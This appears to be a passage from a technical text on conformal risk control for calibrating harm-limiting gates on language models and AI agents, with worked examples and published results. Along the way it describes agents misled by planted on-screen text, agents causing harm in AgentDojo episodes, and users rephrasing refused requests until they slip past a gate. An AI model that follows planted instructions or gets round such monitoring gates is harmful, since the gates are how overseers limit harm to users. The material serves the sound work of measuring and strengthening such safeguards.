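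Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi rank constraints by how many past grid configurations needed them, then use CRC to choose how many of the top-ranked constraints to list. The loss is 1 if a new configuration, such as one with a different line out for maintenance, needs a constraint that is not on the list, and 0 otherwise. A longer list is less likely to leave out a needed constraint.

When the ranking was built from the calibration configurations, the list failed on 16.4% of test configurations, although only 5% was allowed. Such a ranking includes every constraint the calibration configurations need, because it was built from those constraints. A long enough list therefore never fails on the calibration configurations, however often it fails on new ones. The proof of the bound treats each case in turn as the new one, which is valid only if that case was not used to build the candidates.

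The usual three-way split solves this problem if the ranking comes from the training fold. Configurations in the calibration fold are then as likely as new ones to need an unlisted constraint, so their losses reflect how often that happens. The next table gives results with this split for three test networks, named by their number of nodes.

| Network | Splits where a list met a 5% budget | 10% budget | 20% budget | Failures with the whole ranking enforced |
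|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 nodes | None | 3% | 74% | 16.9% |
| 500 nodes | 78% | 99% | 100% | 2.0% |
| 2,000 nodes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

On the smallest network, no list could meet the 5% budget, because even the whole ranking failed on about one configuration in six. CRC with a proper split reveals this problem, which the reused fold would have hidden.

The smallest network also shows why the theorem needs a safe setting. A list met the 10% budget on 3% of splits, and there the chosen lists failed on 18.2% of test configurations. The calibration folds in those splits happened to look easy. The bound applies only to the average over all splits, and only if there is a safe setting to fall back on. If the operator solved the full problem whenever no list qualified, the other 97% of splits would have no failures, and the overall average would be about 0.5%.

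Splitting the data leaves less of it for calibration. On the largest network, Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi had about 40 calibration configurations left, so the smallest budget they could test was about 2.4%, even though the list never failed.

Choosing among gates on the same data used to calibrate them can also break the guarantee. Suppose the operator of the language-model service tries ten scorers that all give random scores, calibrates a gate for each on the 499 calibration requests, and keeps the gate that withholds the fewest responses. Any one gate, chosen in advance, has an expected loss of 2%. The gate that withholds the fewest responses is usually one whose threshold came out too high by luck, and its expected loss is about 2.7%. The operator can avoid this by choosing the scorer on a separate fold and then calibrating a gate only for that scorer.

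### Losses that can fall

Some natural losses fall as a gate becomes more permissive, such as the share of harmful responses among those sent, or a loss that also counts harmful refusals. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an example in which CRC fails badly with such a loss.

Imagine a system with m settings, plus one that refuses everything and has no loss. At each of the m settings, every request has a loss of 1 with probability p, independently of what happens at the other settings. All m settings are equally bad, with an expected loss of p. CRC looks for one whose calibration losses fit the budget. If q is the chance that a given setting passes this test by luck, then

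expected loss = p × [1 − (1 − q)ᵐ].

With 499 calibration requests and a budget of 2%, a setting passes if it has at most 9 losses. A setting with a true loss rate of 3% has about a 7% chance of passing, and one with a true loss rate of 4% has about a 0.4% chance.

| Number of settings (m) | Expected loss if p = 3% | Expected loss if p = 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.4% |
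| 1,000 | 3.0% | 4.0% |

Each additional setting is another chance for a bad one to pass. With p close to 1 and enough settings, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum B. A monotone loss prevents this because if a permissive setting does well on a case, every stricter setting does at least as well on it.

The simplest repair, which Yu and colleagues applied to the step rate, replaces the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This new loss is never smaller than the original, so the CRC bound on it also holds for the original. The repair is cautious, because one bad result at a strict threshold counts against every threshold above it.

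Another repair changes the order of the search. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts at the most cautious setting and stops at the first one that fails. In the example above, the search leaves the safe setting only if the next one passes by luck, so with p = 3% the expected loss is about 0.2%. This order does not guarantee that the expected loss stays within the budget for every loss function. The theorem bounds the expected loss by α + Kε, where K is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the threshold, and ε is how far the threshold moves on average when one calibration case replaces another.

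Prinster and colleagues applied the method to answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo gave to medical questions. Another model split the answers into claims, and the gate removed those with low confidence. The loss was the share of remaining claims that were false, which can go up or down as the gate removes more. Over 25 random splits, the average loss was at or below the budget at every level tested, and the gate kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives, including CRC with monotone losses. However, the theorem does not strictly cover this loss, because the share jumps whenever the gate drops a claim, so no finite K exists.

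*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* derives bounds for three situations from its stability theorem:

- For any loss between 0 and 1, with independent cases, evenly spaced candidate thresholds and one setting that has no loss, the excess over the budget shrinks roughly as 1/√n. With 499 cases and 102 candidates, the formula gives about 10 percentage points.
- If the loss changes smoothly with the threshold, at a rate of at most K, and the average loss crosses the budget once with a slope of at least s, the excess is at most K/(s(n + 1)). A ratio K/s of 5 would give one percentage point with 499 cases. A 0-or-1 loss jumps, so this result does not apply to it.
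- For a system that may decline to answer, the excess depends on how many places in the ranking of cases the threshold can move when the operator removes one case. If it moves five places on average, a 2% budget and 499 cases give an excess of about two percentage points.

The excess in the last item applies to a loss averaged over all questions. The excess in the error rate among answered questions is that figure divided by the share of questions answered, but the paper's corollary omits this division. If a system answers half of its questions, an excess of two points overall becomes four points among the questions it answers.

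Aldirawi and colleagues avoid stability altogether and treat the problem as a search over m candidates. They assume independent cases from one distribution, a loss between 0 and B, and a most cautious setting whose expected loss is within the budget. The expected loss under plain CRC is then at most α + D, where

D = B√(ln(2m) / 2n) + B / (2√(2n ln(2m))).

With 100 candidates and B = 1, D is 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 calibration cases, 1.8 for 10,000 and 0.6 for 100,000. To restore the guarantee at α, the operator runs CRC with a budget of α − D, which the most cautious setting must also meet. If α is 2%, that reduced budget is above zero only with about 8,000 or more calibration cases. A better proof would not help much, because Aldirawi and colleagues also construct data on which plain CRC exceeds its budget by an amount that shrinks no faster than D.

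Their test on COCO photographs suggests that plain CRC often does well anyway. The loss combined a penalty for missed objects with one for listing too many, the budget was 33%, and there were 2,500 calibration images. Over 3,000 random splits, plain CRC had a mean loss close to 33%, so the non-monotone loss did little harm. Lowering the budget by D reduced the mean loss to about 31% but raised the average number of objects listed from 5.1 to 8.7. Making each loss monotone raised that number to 12.6. The corrected rule still had no guarantee, because D was about 3.7 points, which lowered the budget to about 29%, and even the most cautious setting had a loss of about 32%.

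### Systems that change their own data

Sometimes the operator causes the shift. For example, a company might calibrate a gate on one language model's responses, then train the model further and deploy the new version. The calibration cases no longer represent the responses the gate now receives. But the company can calculate how likely each version is to give a particular response, so it doesn't have to estimate the likelihood ratio.

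*Conformal Policy Control* uses this to set how far a new version may depart from an old one. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The method starts with a safe policy, whose expected loss is known to be within the budget, and a new policy trained for better performance. It caps the new policy's probability for each action at β times the safe policy's, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the safe policy takes a risky action 1% of the time and the new one takes it 20% of the time, β = 5 caps the probability at 5%, and rescaling raises it to 5.9%. Increasing β moves the system's behavior from the safe policy toward the new one.

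To choose β, the method weights past losses by the likelihood ratio between the capped policy and the policies that produced the data, and adds a worst-case loss for the next action. It raises β step by step and stops before the weighted average exceeds the budget. The theorem bounds the expected loss by

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε is the average relative change in β when one past case is exchanged for another. Besides a safe starting policy, it requires that the policies can all take the same actions and that the situations the system faces do not change. The exact weights involve every possible ordering of the data, which is too much to compute, so Prinster and colleagues use an approximation in their experiments that the theorem does not cover.

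One experiment tested the method on an artificial problem that imitates protein design. Over several rounds, a small language model proposed sequences, received scores and trained on the results. Infeasible sequences counted as a loss. More than 80% of the proposals became infeasible without control, but the rate followed the chosen budget when control was applied. Budgets somewhat above 60% led to slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. In a second experiment, a model chose its training examples from three datasets, with a 20% budget for examples that broke a constraint. The violations stayed within budget while the model's prediction error fell.

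These results show that the method can control a shift that the system creates, though the budgets were loose. Likelihood ratios may be a serious obstacle for long text. If a new model makes each token of a 500-token response just 1% more likely, the response becomes about 145 times as likely. Capping the ratio at 5 or 10 would then keep the new model very close to the old one.

The theorem also doesn't cover users who react to the gate. In the running example, the gate stops 21 of the 30 harmful responses and lets the other 30% through. If people rephrase their request after a refusal, and each attempt has the same independent 30% chance of getting past the gate, 83% of them will succeed within five attempts. Logs from a service without a gate contain no such retries, so replaying them wouldn't reveal the problem.

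## When the budget changes no decision

Even when every assumption holds, CRC can choose a threshold at which the gate stops nothing. The bound is then true, but the service behaves as it would without a gate. This usually happens because the model was already within budget. A stricter rule elsewhere in the system or a second budget that shares the threshold can have the same effect.

### A model that is already within budget

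At the most permissive threshold the gate sends everything, so the calibration losses are the ungated ones. CRC picks that threshold if those losses plus the worst-case loss B fit the budget. This gives a break-even budget for each calibration fold:

α₀ = (B + total ungated calibration loss) / (n + 1).

The gate lets every case through if the budget is α₀ or more, but must stop at least one harmful calibration case if the budget is smaller.

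In the running example, 30 of the 499 calibration requests drew a harmful response, so the break-even budget was 31/500, or 6.2%, and a budget of 2% was binding. Suppose instead that only 6 requests drew one. With the gate fully open, the corrected sum is 7 and the limit is still 10, so CRC sets the threshold to 1.00. The break-even budget is now 7/500, or 1.4%, and every budget from 1.4% upward gives the same gate.

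The scorer does not affect this result. If the operator replaced its scores with random numbers, the gate would still be open and the guarantee would be the same. Expected harm is still at most 2%, but this is due to the requests and the language model rather than the gate.

When the ungated loss μ is close to the budget, whether the budget restricts the gate depends on which requests happen to be in the calibration fold. With 499 independent requests in the fold and a budget of 2%, the gate opens fully whenever nine or fewer of the responses are harmful.

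| Ungated loss (μ) | Chance that the gate opens fully |
|---|---|
| 1% | 97% |
| 1.2% | 92% |
| 1.5% | 78% |
| 2% | 46% |
| 3% | 7% |
| 4% | 0.4% |

An open gate therefore does not prove that the ungated loss is within budget. If μ is 3%, about one operator in 14 will get an open gate and an expected loss of 3%. The CRC bound allows for this because it averages over all the folds the operator might have drawn.

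### One gate at four budgets

In the AgentDojo experiments of Yu and colleagues, a gate went from almost always stopping the agent to never stopping it as the budget grew. Their main gate, G-CARB, gives the scorer only the earlier records that connect to the proposed action. A control gate gives it the same number of records, always including the proposed action but otherwise chosen at random. The two gates performed similarly. In the next table, the thresholds are G-CARB's, and the last two columns are the control gate's averages over 200 random splits.

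| Model | Budget | G-CARB threshold: median (range) | Episodes stopped | Harm per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 2.5% | 0.44 (0.13 to 0.58) | 97.7% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 5% | 0.58 (0.44 to 0.72) | 51.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 10% | 0.99 (all splits) | 33.2% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 20% | 1.00 (all splits) | 0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 | 2.5% | 0.13 (0.13 to 0.25) | 100% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 | 5% | 0.25 (0.13 to 0.44) | 99.2% | 4.1% |
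| Qwen3 | 10% | 0.58 (0.44 to 0.58) | 53.5% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3 | 20% | 0.99 (0.99 to 1.00) | 32.0% | 15.9% |

Without a gate, Qwen2.5 caused harm in 13.3% of episodes, already below the 20% budget. At that budget, G-CARB's threshold was 1.00 in all 200 splits, and the gate stopped no episodes. The gate did intervene when run on the same episodes with budgets of 5% and 10%.

A budget is binding only when it is below the break-even budget. For Qwen2.5, a calibration fold of 492 episodes contained about 65 of the 130 harmful ones, so the break-even budget was about 66/493, or 13.4%. For Qwen3, which had 221 harmful episodes, it was about 22.6%. A budget of 20% was therefore binding for Qwen3 but not for Qwen2.5.

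For Qwen3, the 20% budget did not restrict the gate in at least one of the 200 splits, because the range in the table reaches 1.00. The gate opens fully at this budget if the calibration fold has 97 or fewer harmful episodes. Random assignment puts about 110 there on average, but should put 97 or fewer there about 2% of the time.

The threshold's value can be a misleading guide to how much the control gate blocks. In the 10% row for Qwen2.5, the threshold is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1, but the gate still stopped a third of the episodes. The scorer adds fixed weights for warning signs and caps the total at 1, so many risky actions get the top score. A payment that carries private data, for example, collects at least 1.24 points before the cap. Raising the threshold from 0.99 to 1.00 lets through all the actions with the top score.

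A budget that does not bind also makes it impossible to compare gates or their scorers. At a 5% budget, G-CARB's stop rate on Qwen2.5 episodes was 16.3 percentage points lower than that of a gate that gave the scorer the agent's whole history, and the agent's task completion rate was 10.2 points higher. At 20%, no gate stopped any episodes, and the agent completed 43.6% of its tasks with every gate.

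### A phone agent with no reported ungated loss

A published result may not include the figures needed to tell whether a budget was binding. The paper on CORA, the smartphone gate that Feng and colleagues built, omits them, though its other figures give some clues.

CORA's scorer, the Guardian, is a vision-language model with a small added layer that turns the user's goal, the current screen, the recent history and the proposed action into a risk score. If the score is above the threshold, a second model, the Diagnostician, explains the risk and then chooses whether to abort, ask the user to confirm, or have the agent reconsider. The Goal-Lock rule fixes the user's goal at the start and treats text on the screen as untrusted evidence, so that a planted message cannot change the task.

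Feng and colleagues report results for 1,075 labelled actions with a budget of 5%. CRC set the threshold at 0.952. The gate let 967 actions through and withheld 108. Of the actions it let through, 26 were harmful, or 2.42% of all 1,075.

The budget may still have had an effect even though the realised loss, 2.42%, was about half the 5% allowed. The relevant comparison is between the budget and the ungated loss, which was between 2.42% if none of the 108 withheld actions were harmful and 12.5% if all were. The ungated loss was above 5% if at least 28 were harmful.

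The 5% budget seems likely to have been binding. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.952 let 10 more actions through, and 6 of them were harmful. If the withheld actions, which have still higher scores, were harmful at the same rate, the ungated loss was about 8.4%. In another test at the same threshold, Feng and colleagues replaced the Diagnostician with fixed rules and measured executed harm of 8.84%. A system cannot carry out more harmful actions than the data contain, so if both tests used the same labelled actions, the ungated loss was at least 8.84%, which is above the budget.

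In the second test, with the normal Diagnostician, executed harm was 5.67%, which is over budget, although the same threshold had given 2.42% before. The paper does not explain the difference. The higher figure may include actions that the gate rejected and the Diagnostician then allowed. If so, the gate met the budget but the complete system did not.

The paper also leaves unclear whether the 2.42% is a held-out result, because it calls the 1,075 actions both a calibration pool and a holdout set. On calibration cases, CRC would meet the budget by construction. The threshold of 0.378 that CRC set without Goal-Lock suggests that the holdout set was separate. Only 52 harmful actions passed at 0.5, which gives a corrected average of 53/1,076, or 4.9%, so the standard rule would have given a threshold of 0.5 or higher if these had been the calibration cases.

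The paper's results on Harm-150 come from different data, a set of 150 risky phone tasks that people wrote for testing. In some tasks, the user asks for something harmful. In others, text on the screen is meant to mislead the agent, or the agent is likely to make a dangerous mistake. The base agent, AutoGLM, carried out a harmful action on 3.58% of steps without CORA and on 4.37% with it.

AutoGLM executed 44% of steps and CORA executed 80%, so AutoGLM's 3.58% loss can't be used as CORA's loss without the gate. It therefore doesn't show that a 5% budget was nonbinding or that the gate made the agent more dangerous. A gate can only withhold actions, so removing it from CORA's run could not have brought harm below 4.37%. CORA also did less harm per executed step. The rates are 5.3% for CORA and 6.4% for AutoGLM in the paper's table, but 5.5% and 8.1% when calculated with the paper's formulas,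 so the table may not follow the stated definitions exactly.

The 4.37% does not confirm the bound either. CORA's threshold came from ordinary agent runs, and Harm-150 contains only tasks chosen for their risk, so the two sets of data are not exchangeable.

Feng and colleagues also built a matching set of 150 harmless tasks. CORA called the Diagnostician on 0.42% of steps in these tasks, compared with 19.23% on Harm-150. Whether a budget binds therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks. If 1% of steps in ordinary use came from risky tasks, the ungated loss could not exceed 1%. An operator who calibrated on that traffic with a 5% budget would get an open gate, however dangerous the risky tasks were.

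### A stricter rule elsewhere

A budget can also have no effect when another rule already stops the risky cases. Suppose the company running the service has a fixed policy of withholding any response with a risk score above 0.35. In the original example with 30 harmful responses, CRC gave a threshold of 0.43. The policy withholds every response that this threshold would, plus those scoring between 0.35 and 0.43, so the threshold changes no decision.

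The operator may not notice this if its logs come from a service where the policy was already active. If 7 of the 30 harmful responses score 0.35 or less, the logs contain 7 harmful responses served out of 499 requests, the corrected sum is 8, and CRC opens the gate fully. The resulting 2% bound is correct for the gate and the policy together. If someone later removes the policy because they think the gate alone guarantees 2%, all 30 harmful responses get through, and the rate of harm is 6%.

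Jin and Egami prove a result of this kind for rules that decide who receives a treatment. Their best rule must keep the worst-case probability of harm within a budget. It ranks people by expected benefit per unit of possible harm and treats them in that order until it has used up the budget or nobody left is expected to benefit. In the second case, it treats everyone with a positive expected benefit, so the budget doesn't affect who is treated.

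Suppose half of the patients are expected to benefit from treatment and have a worst-case harm probability of 6%. The other half are not expected to benefit, and their worst-case probability is 10%. Treating everyone could harm up to 8% of patients, which would exceed a 5% budget. But the benefit rule treats only the first half, which could harm at most 3% of all patients, so the budget changes no decision. Checking whether a budget binds therefore requires measuring the loss without the budget but with every other rule in place.

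Jin and Egami applied their method to deciding which people should talk to an AI model that tries to argue them out of a conspiracy theory, with a harm budget of 2.5%. Treating all 667 people in the test group gave an estimated harm rate of 3.92%, an estimate designed to err on the high side. One version of the method treats as many people as the budget allows, and it selected 615. The budget accounts for all 52 exclusions, because this version has no rule for excluding people who are not expected to benefit. Another version, which maximises the average outcome, selected 605. It does exclude people who are not expected to benefit, so the count alone does not show how many of its 62 exclusions were due to the budget.

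### Several budgets for one threshold

An operator may set separate budgets for different kinds of harm but use one threshold for all of them. Suppose the service has a budget of 2% for harmful responses of any kind and 0.4% for leaks of private data. With 499 calibration requests, the leak budget allows one leak, because 500 × 0.004 = 2 and the worst-case loss uses up 1. If the second-lowest leak score is 0.31, the threshold for leaks is 0.30. The threshold for all harm is still 0.43, so the operator uses 0.30 to meet both budgets, and the 2% budget changes no decision.

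The service has to use 0.30, the lower of the two thresholds. Both bounds still hold, because lowering a threshold never increases either loss. But the operator could raise the 2% budget to 3%, or drop it, without changing any decision.

The smallest budget does not always set the threshold. If the calibration fold contained only one leak, the 0.4% budget would allow every response, and the 2% budget would set the threshold. The operator has to compute a threshold for each budget and compare them. One budget does not override another when each kind of harm has its own threshold, as in the gates that Rahman and colleagues calibrated for different fields of a tool call.

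### How to test whether a budget binds

The quickest test is to compare the ungated loss with the budget. The operator needs logs from a system without the gate but with all its other rules active, and has to use the same loss and denominator as the budget. If the two are close, the test is inconclusive. Six harmful responses in 499 requests is a rate of 1.2%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 2.6%, which includes the 2% budget. In Jin and Egami's application, the estimate of 3.92% is likewise only about 1.3 standard errors above the budget of 2.5%.

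Uddin and Bauer publish the numbers for this test in their study of routing between GPT-4 and cheaper models. For each of ten cheap models, they report π, the share of questions that do not end in failure (a wrong answer where GPT-4 is right), and they calculate

C = (1 − π)(1 − α) / (πα).

C indicates how good a gate must be, and a higher value means that safe routing is harder. It also shows whether the budget is binding, because C is below 1 exactly when the ungated failure rate, 1 − π, is below the budget, α. On the mathematics set GSM8K, with a budget of 30%, two of the ten models have a C below 1. Claude 2 would fail on 6.8% of all questions and GPT-3.5 on 26.4%, so an operator could send every question to either model without a gate. Mixtral would fail on 35.4%, so the budget is binding for it. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, with a budget of 20%, none of the ten models is within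 budget without a gate. Mixtral comes closest, at 21.6%.

A second test is whether the threshold is at its upper limit, the highest candidate. This limit may be less than 1 if the operator takes the candidates from the scores in the calibration fold. As the G-CARB results show, a threshold one step below the limit can stop a third of all cases, so the operator should also count the cases that the gate withholds. Repeating the calibration on many random splits shows how much the answer depends on the choice of split. For Qwen2.5, the 20% budget was non-binding in every split, which is much stronger evidence than an open gate in one split.

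The third test is to change the budget and count the decisions that change. Overman and Bayati did this with Conformal Arbitrage, their method for handing decisions from a primary model to a more cautious guardian. In one experiment, the primary model, GPT-4.1, scored two replies to a prompt for helpfulness alone. If the gap between the scores was large enough, the method chose the higher-scoring reply. Otherwise a guardian rule picked the less harmful one. CRC set the required gap, and a larger gap made it harder for the primary model's choice to stand. The loss was the difference in severity between the chosen reply and the safer one, on a scale from 0 to 3.

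| Budget | Average loss | Prompts handed to the guardian | More helpful reply chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardian | 0.676 | 0% | 51.9% |
| 0.60 | 0.571 | 19.0% | 47.5% |
| 0.50 | 0.482 | 35.6% | 44.3% |
| 0.40 | 0.379 | 51.8% | 39.3% |
| 0.30 | 0.245 | 71.7% | 32.5% |
| 0.20 | 0.161 | 82.2% | 27.0% |
| 0.10 | 0.080 | 91.8% | 21.4% |

All six budgets are below the ungated loss, so all of them are binding, and each step down sends another 10% to 20% of prompts to the guardian. Budgets above about 0.68 would all give the result in the first row.

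Whether the six budgets bind depends on how Overman and Bayati chose their data. From about 90,000 prompts, they kept the 3,552 where the two replies differed in severity and the more helpful reply was not the safer one. On the other prompts, helpfulness and safety do not conflict. If the primary model always picked the safer reply on those prompts, its average loss over all the prompts would be about 0.03, and none of the budgets would bind.

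A better model can also stop a budget from binding. In another experiment, Overman and Bayati used GPT-4.1 as the guardian for a cheaper model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The loss was 1 if the guardian was right but the cheaper model had ruled out the correct answer. With GPT-4.1 nano, which got 56% of questions right, 27.7% of questions went to the guardian under a budget of 25%. GPT-4.1 mini got 77% right, so its average loss without the guardian was at most 23%, and the same budget would usually leave almost every question to mini. Overman and Bayati instead tested mini with budgets of 5% and 2.5%, which did bind, and 23.9% and 41.2% of questions went to the guardian, respectively.

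Even when the budget is binding, the gate may not pick the right cases. With nano and the 25% budget, the system was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than one that chose questions for the guardian at random at the same cost. At the stricter budgets, it was 1.6 to 3.1 points more accurate.

Because coarse scores can give two binding budgets the same threshold, a sweep should include at least one budget above the break-even value.

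The last test is to compare the CRC threshold with one chosen without the bound. Comparing it with a fully open gate shows what the budget changes, while comparing it with a threshold tuned to the same budget without a statistical correction shows what the guarantee adds. In the running example, the CRC threshold stops 21 of the 30 harmful responses that an open gate would let through, but the guarantee adds nothing because the uncorrected rule gives the same threshold.

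Uddin and Bauer made the second comparison with their high-probability guarantee. On GSM8K, the threshold with the guarantee sent 36.7% of test questions to Mixtral, and a threshold tuned without it sent 59.6%, so the guarantee changed the decision on 23% of questions. On MMLU, the figures were 90.3% and 92.6%, only 2.3 points apart.

The paper stresses that the tuned threshold exceeded the GSM8K budget, with a failure rate of 31.7% against a limit of 30%. That excess is about one standard error for the roughly 670 questions involved, so this single split is weak evidence that the tuned threshold is unsafe, though it is good evidence that the guarantee made the gate much more cautious.

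### What a non-binding bound is worth

A bound can be useful even if it changes no decisions. A customer or regulator may only want to know that the expected rate of harm is at most 2%, whichever part of the system keeps it that low. An operator who finds that a model is well within budget may also decide that it does not need a gate, which avoids running a scorer and withholding harmless answers.

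For these purposes, though, counting the harmful responses is simpler and can support a stronger claim. With 6 harmful responses in 499 requests, the exact 95% upper limit on the ungated loss is about 2.4%. Unlike the CRC bound, this limit applies to the service's own rate of harm. The operator therefore can't say with 95% confidence that this rate is within 2%, even though CRC has opened the gate, but could say so with four or fewer harmful responses.

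The gate may also be useful as a standby. Suppose the rate of harm rises from 1.2% to 6%. If the operator recalibrates on 499 new requests, more than nine of the responses will almost certainly be harmful, and CRC will lower the threshold. But this protection depends on fresh labels, so an operator who calibrates once a month and needs two weeks to label the cases could serve harmful responses at the higher rate for six weeks. An open gate would stop none of them during that time, while a threshold of 0.43 would at least stop those with high scores.

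An operator relying on a standby gate also has to check that its scorer works. While the gate is open, a broken scorer causes no visible errors, because no decision depends on it. Running the scorer on logged cases at a stricter trial budget would reveal the problem, given enough harmful cases. With only six, the operator would need to collect more or write realistic test cases. The written cases would help test the scorer but could not go into the calibration fold, because they would not be exchangeable with the service's real traffic.

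## How much of the budget the procedure leaves unused

The expected loss can be below the budget even when the budget binds. In the running example, with 499 calibration requests and a budget of 2%, the expected loss is exactly 2%, but only because no two scores tie and 500 × 0.02 is a whole number. In other settings, CRC's expected loss can be well below the budget, and the gate then withholds responses that the budget would have allowed. A high-probability guarantee leaves even more of the budget unused.

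### A lower bound on the expected loss

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that CRC is not too cautious. Under some extra conditions,

E[L(τ̂)] ≥ α − 2B/(n + 1).

The cases must be independent draws from one distribution, which is stronger than exchangeability, and losses can't be negative. The probability that a case's loss jumps at any given threshold must also be zero, which rules out tied scores. The budget must also bind, a condition missing from the printed theorem. A service that never caused harm would meet all the printed conditions, but its expected loss would be 0 whatever the budget.

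The gap has two sources, and each can contribute up to B/(n + 1). First, the operator adds a worst-case loss for the new case, which may in fact have no loss. Second, a slightly more permissive threshold can make one case's loss jump by as much as B, so the corrected sum may have to stop almost B short of its limit. Without ties, only one case's loss jumps at a time.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that no constant smaller than 2 works for losses in general. For a 0-or-1 loss the gap is at most 1/(n + 1), and it comes entirely from rounding. If enough cases are harmful and no scores tie, the expected loss is (n + 1)α rounded down to a whole number and then divided by n + 1. The table uses a budget of 2% and B = 1.

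| Calibration cases | 2B/(n + 1), in percentage points | Lower bound, any loss | Lower bound, 0-or-1 loss | Exact value, 0-or-1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.92 | 0% | 0.04% | 1.96% |
| 499 | 0.40 | 1.60% | 1.80% | 2.00% |
| 5,000 | 0.04 | 1.96% | 1.98% | 2.00% |

For a 2% budget and 50 calibration cases, the general lower bound on expected loss, α − 2B/(n + 1), is negative and therefore uninformative. With 5,000 cases, the gap between expected loss and the budget hardly matters. In the polyp experiment, which used 1,000 calibration images, the mean loss was 0.13 percentage points below the budget, within the theorem's limit of 0.20.

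Rounding can leave much of the budget unused when the calibration fold is small. With a 2% budget and 98 calibration requests, (n + 1)α is 1.98, which rounds down to 1, so the expected loss is 1/99, or about 1%. With 99 requests, the expected loss is 2/100, the full 2%.

### Tied scores

Ties can make the gap much larger than the theorem allows. Suppose the scorer in the running example gives only a few different scores. Among the 500 requests, including the new one, four harmful responses share the lowest score, three share the next and six share the one after that. The gate has to admit or block all responses with the same score. Admitting the third score would let through 13 harmful responses, which is too many, so the gate admits only the lowest two scores, and the expected loss is 7/500, or 1.4%. A short list of candidate thresholds has the same effect, because the gate treats all scores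 between two neighbouring candidates alike.

Language models often produce coarse scores. *Conformal Cascade* (2026), which calibrates a system that passes questions between several models, uses a score that moves in steps of 1/16. Its measured miss rates were sometimes below the target, and the paper attributes this to tied scores.

The operator can break ties at random. In the example, the operator would add a random number, smaller than the gap between neighbouring scores, to each calibration score and to the score of every new request. With finely spaced thresholds, the expected loss would return to 10/500. Angelopoulos and colleagues, in their textbook on conformal prediction, describe a randomised comparison of scores that makes coverage exactly equal to its target, which also removes the rounding gap. For a gate with 98 calibration requests, the equivalent is a single random draw after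 calibration that lets one harmful calibration response through with probability 98%, and otherwise none. The expected loss is then (0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 1)/99, which is exactly 2%.

A drawback of randomising is that the gate may send a response to one user and withhold an identical one from another. Randomising is more clearly useful in research. *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2023) uses randomised cut-offs when it compares methods, so that ties or rounding alone don't make one method's intervals wider than another's.

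*Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang et al., 2025) removes ties in a different way, by dividing the calibration cases into batches and replacing each batch with a randomly weighted average of its losses. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, this method's loss followed the budget closely, while plain CRC's loss stayed below it. However, the worst-case loss that the method adds for the new case counts as much as a whole batch of calibration cases, so it takes up a large share of a small budget. With 500 requests in 100 batches of five and equal weights, a 2% budget would allow only 5 harmful calibration responses, and the expected loss would be about 1.2%. The batches would leave more of the budget unused than the ties did in the example above.

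### A maximum that is too large

CRC adds the maximum possible loss, B, to the calibration losses to account for the new case, so setting B too high wastes budget. Suppose an operator rates harm from 0 to 10 and accepts an average of 0.1. With 499 calibration cases, the calibration losses plus B can total at most 50, and B takes up 10 of that. If no response could rate above 4, the operator could set B to 4 instead. The operator has to know this limit in advance, because a new case can rate higher than every case in the calibration fold.

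*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) lets the added loss depend on the setting. At each setting, the operator adds the largest loss any case could have there. This rule, called envelope CRC, is still valid and is never more cautious than plain CRC.

*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, by Bai and Ramdas, shows how much this can matter in an experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, which form 20 groups of five. For each image, the system can name one class, name a group, or return all 100 classes. The loss is 0 if the answer includes the true class. Otherwise it is 1/2 or 1, depending on how much broader the answer would have to be to include it. In one version, the system chooses the level of detail at random, with the same probabilities for every image. When it nearly always returns all 100 classes, the largest possible expected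 loss is close to 0, but plain CRC still adds 1.

With 50 calibration images and a budget of 2%, the corrected sum can be at most 1.02. Plain CRC's correction is 1, which leaves 0.02 for all the calibration losses together. Its mean loss was 0.04%, and its answers contained 99.5 classes on average. With envelope CRC, the mean loss was 1.96%, and the average fell to 78.0 classes.

An envelope does not help a gate with a 0-or-1 loss. At any threshold where the gate sends a response, that response could be harmful, so the largest possible loss is 1.

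### Losses forced to be monotone

Making a loss monotone by replacing its value at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one also leaves budget unused. The bound then applies to the replacement value, which may be far above the real loss.

In the earlier example, the second of the agent's ten actions is harmful. Its harm rate per step falls from 1/2 to 1/10 if it finishes, but the monotone version stays at 1/2. With 499 calibration episodes and a 2% budget, the monotone losses can total at most 9, which allows 18 such episodes. If all 18 run to the end, their real losses total 1.8, an average of about 0.4% over the calibration fold.

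Aldirawi and colleagues subtract a safety margin from the budget instead of forcing the loss to be monotone. With 10,000 cases and 100 candidate thresholds, this margin takes up only about 9% of a 20% budget. With 1,000 cases, it is larger than a 2% budget, so forcing the loss to be monotone is the better choice.

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a less conservative repair, which makes the average loss monotone rather than making each case's loss monotone. Different cases may reach their highest loss at different thresholds, so the peak of the average is usually lower than the average of the peaks. The guarantee for this version holds only in the limit of a large calibration fold. They leave open whether adding the usual correction would make it hold for finite samples.

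### Spending what is left

Bai and Ramdas propose a method, called recertification, that takes any valid CRC rule and uses up part of its unspent budget. It starts from the leave-one-out total in the proof of the CRC bound, which a valid rule keeps within (n + 1)α for every set S of n + 1 cases. If T(S) is that total, the unused budget on S is

Δ(S) = (n + 1)α − T(S).

Recertification divides Δ(S) equally among the n + 1 left-out cases, so each one's loss may rise by Δ(S)/(n + 1). The total loss then stays within (n + 1)α, and the new rule is valid. The operator does not know the new case, so it must do this calculation for every possible next case. It then chooses the least cautious setting at which none of them would exceed its share.

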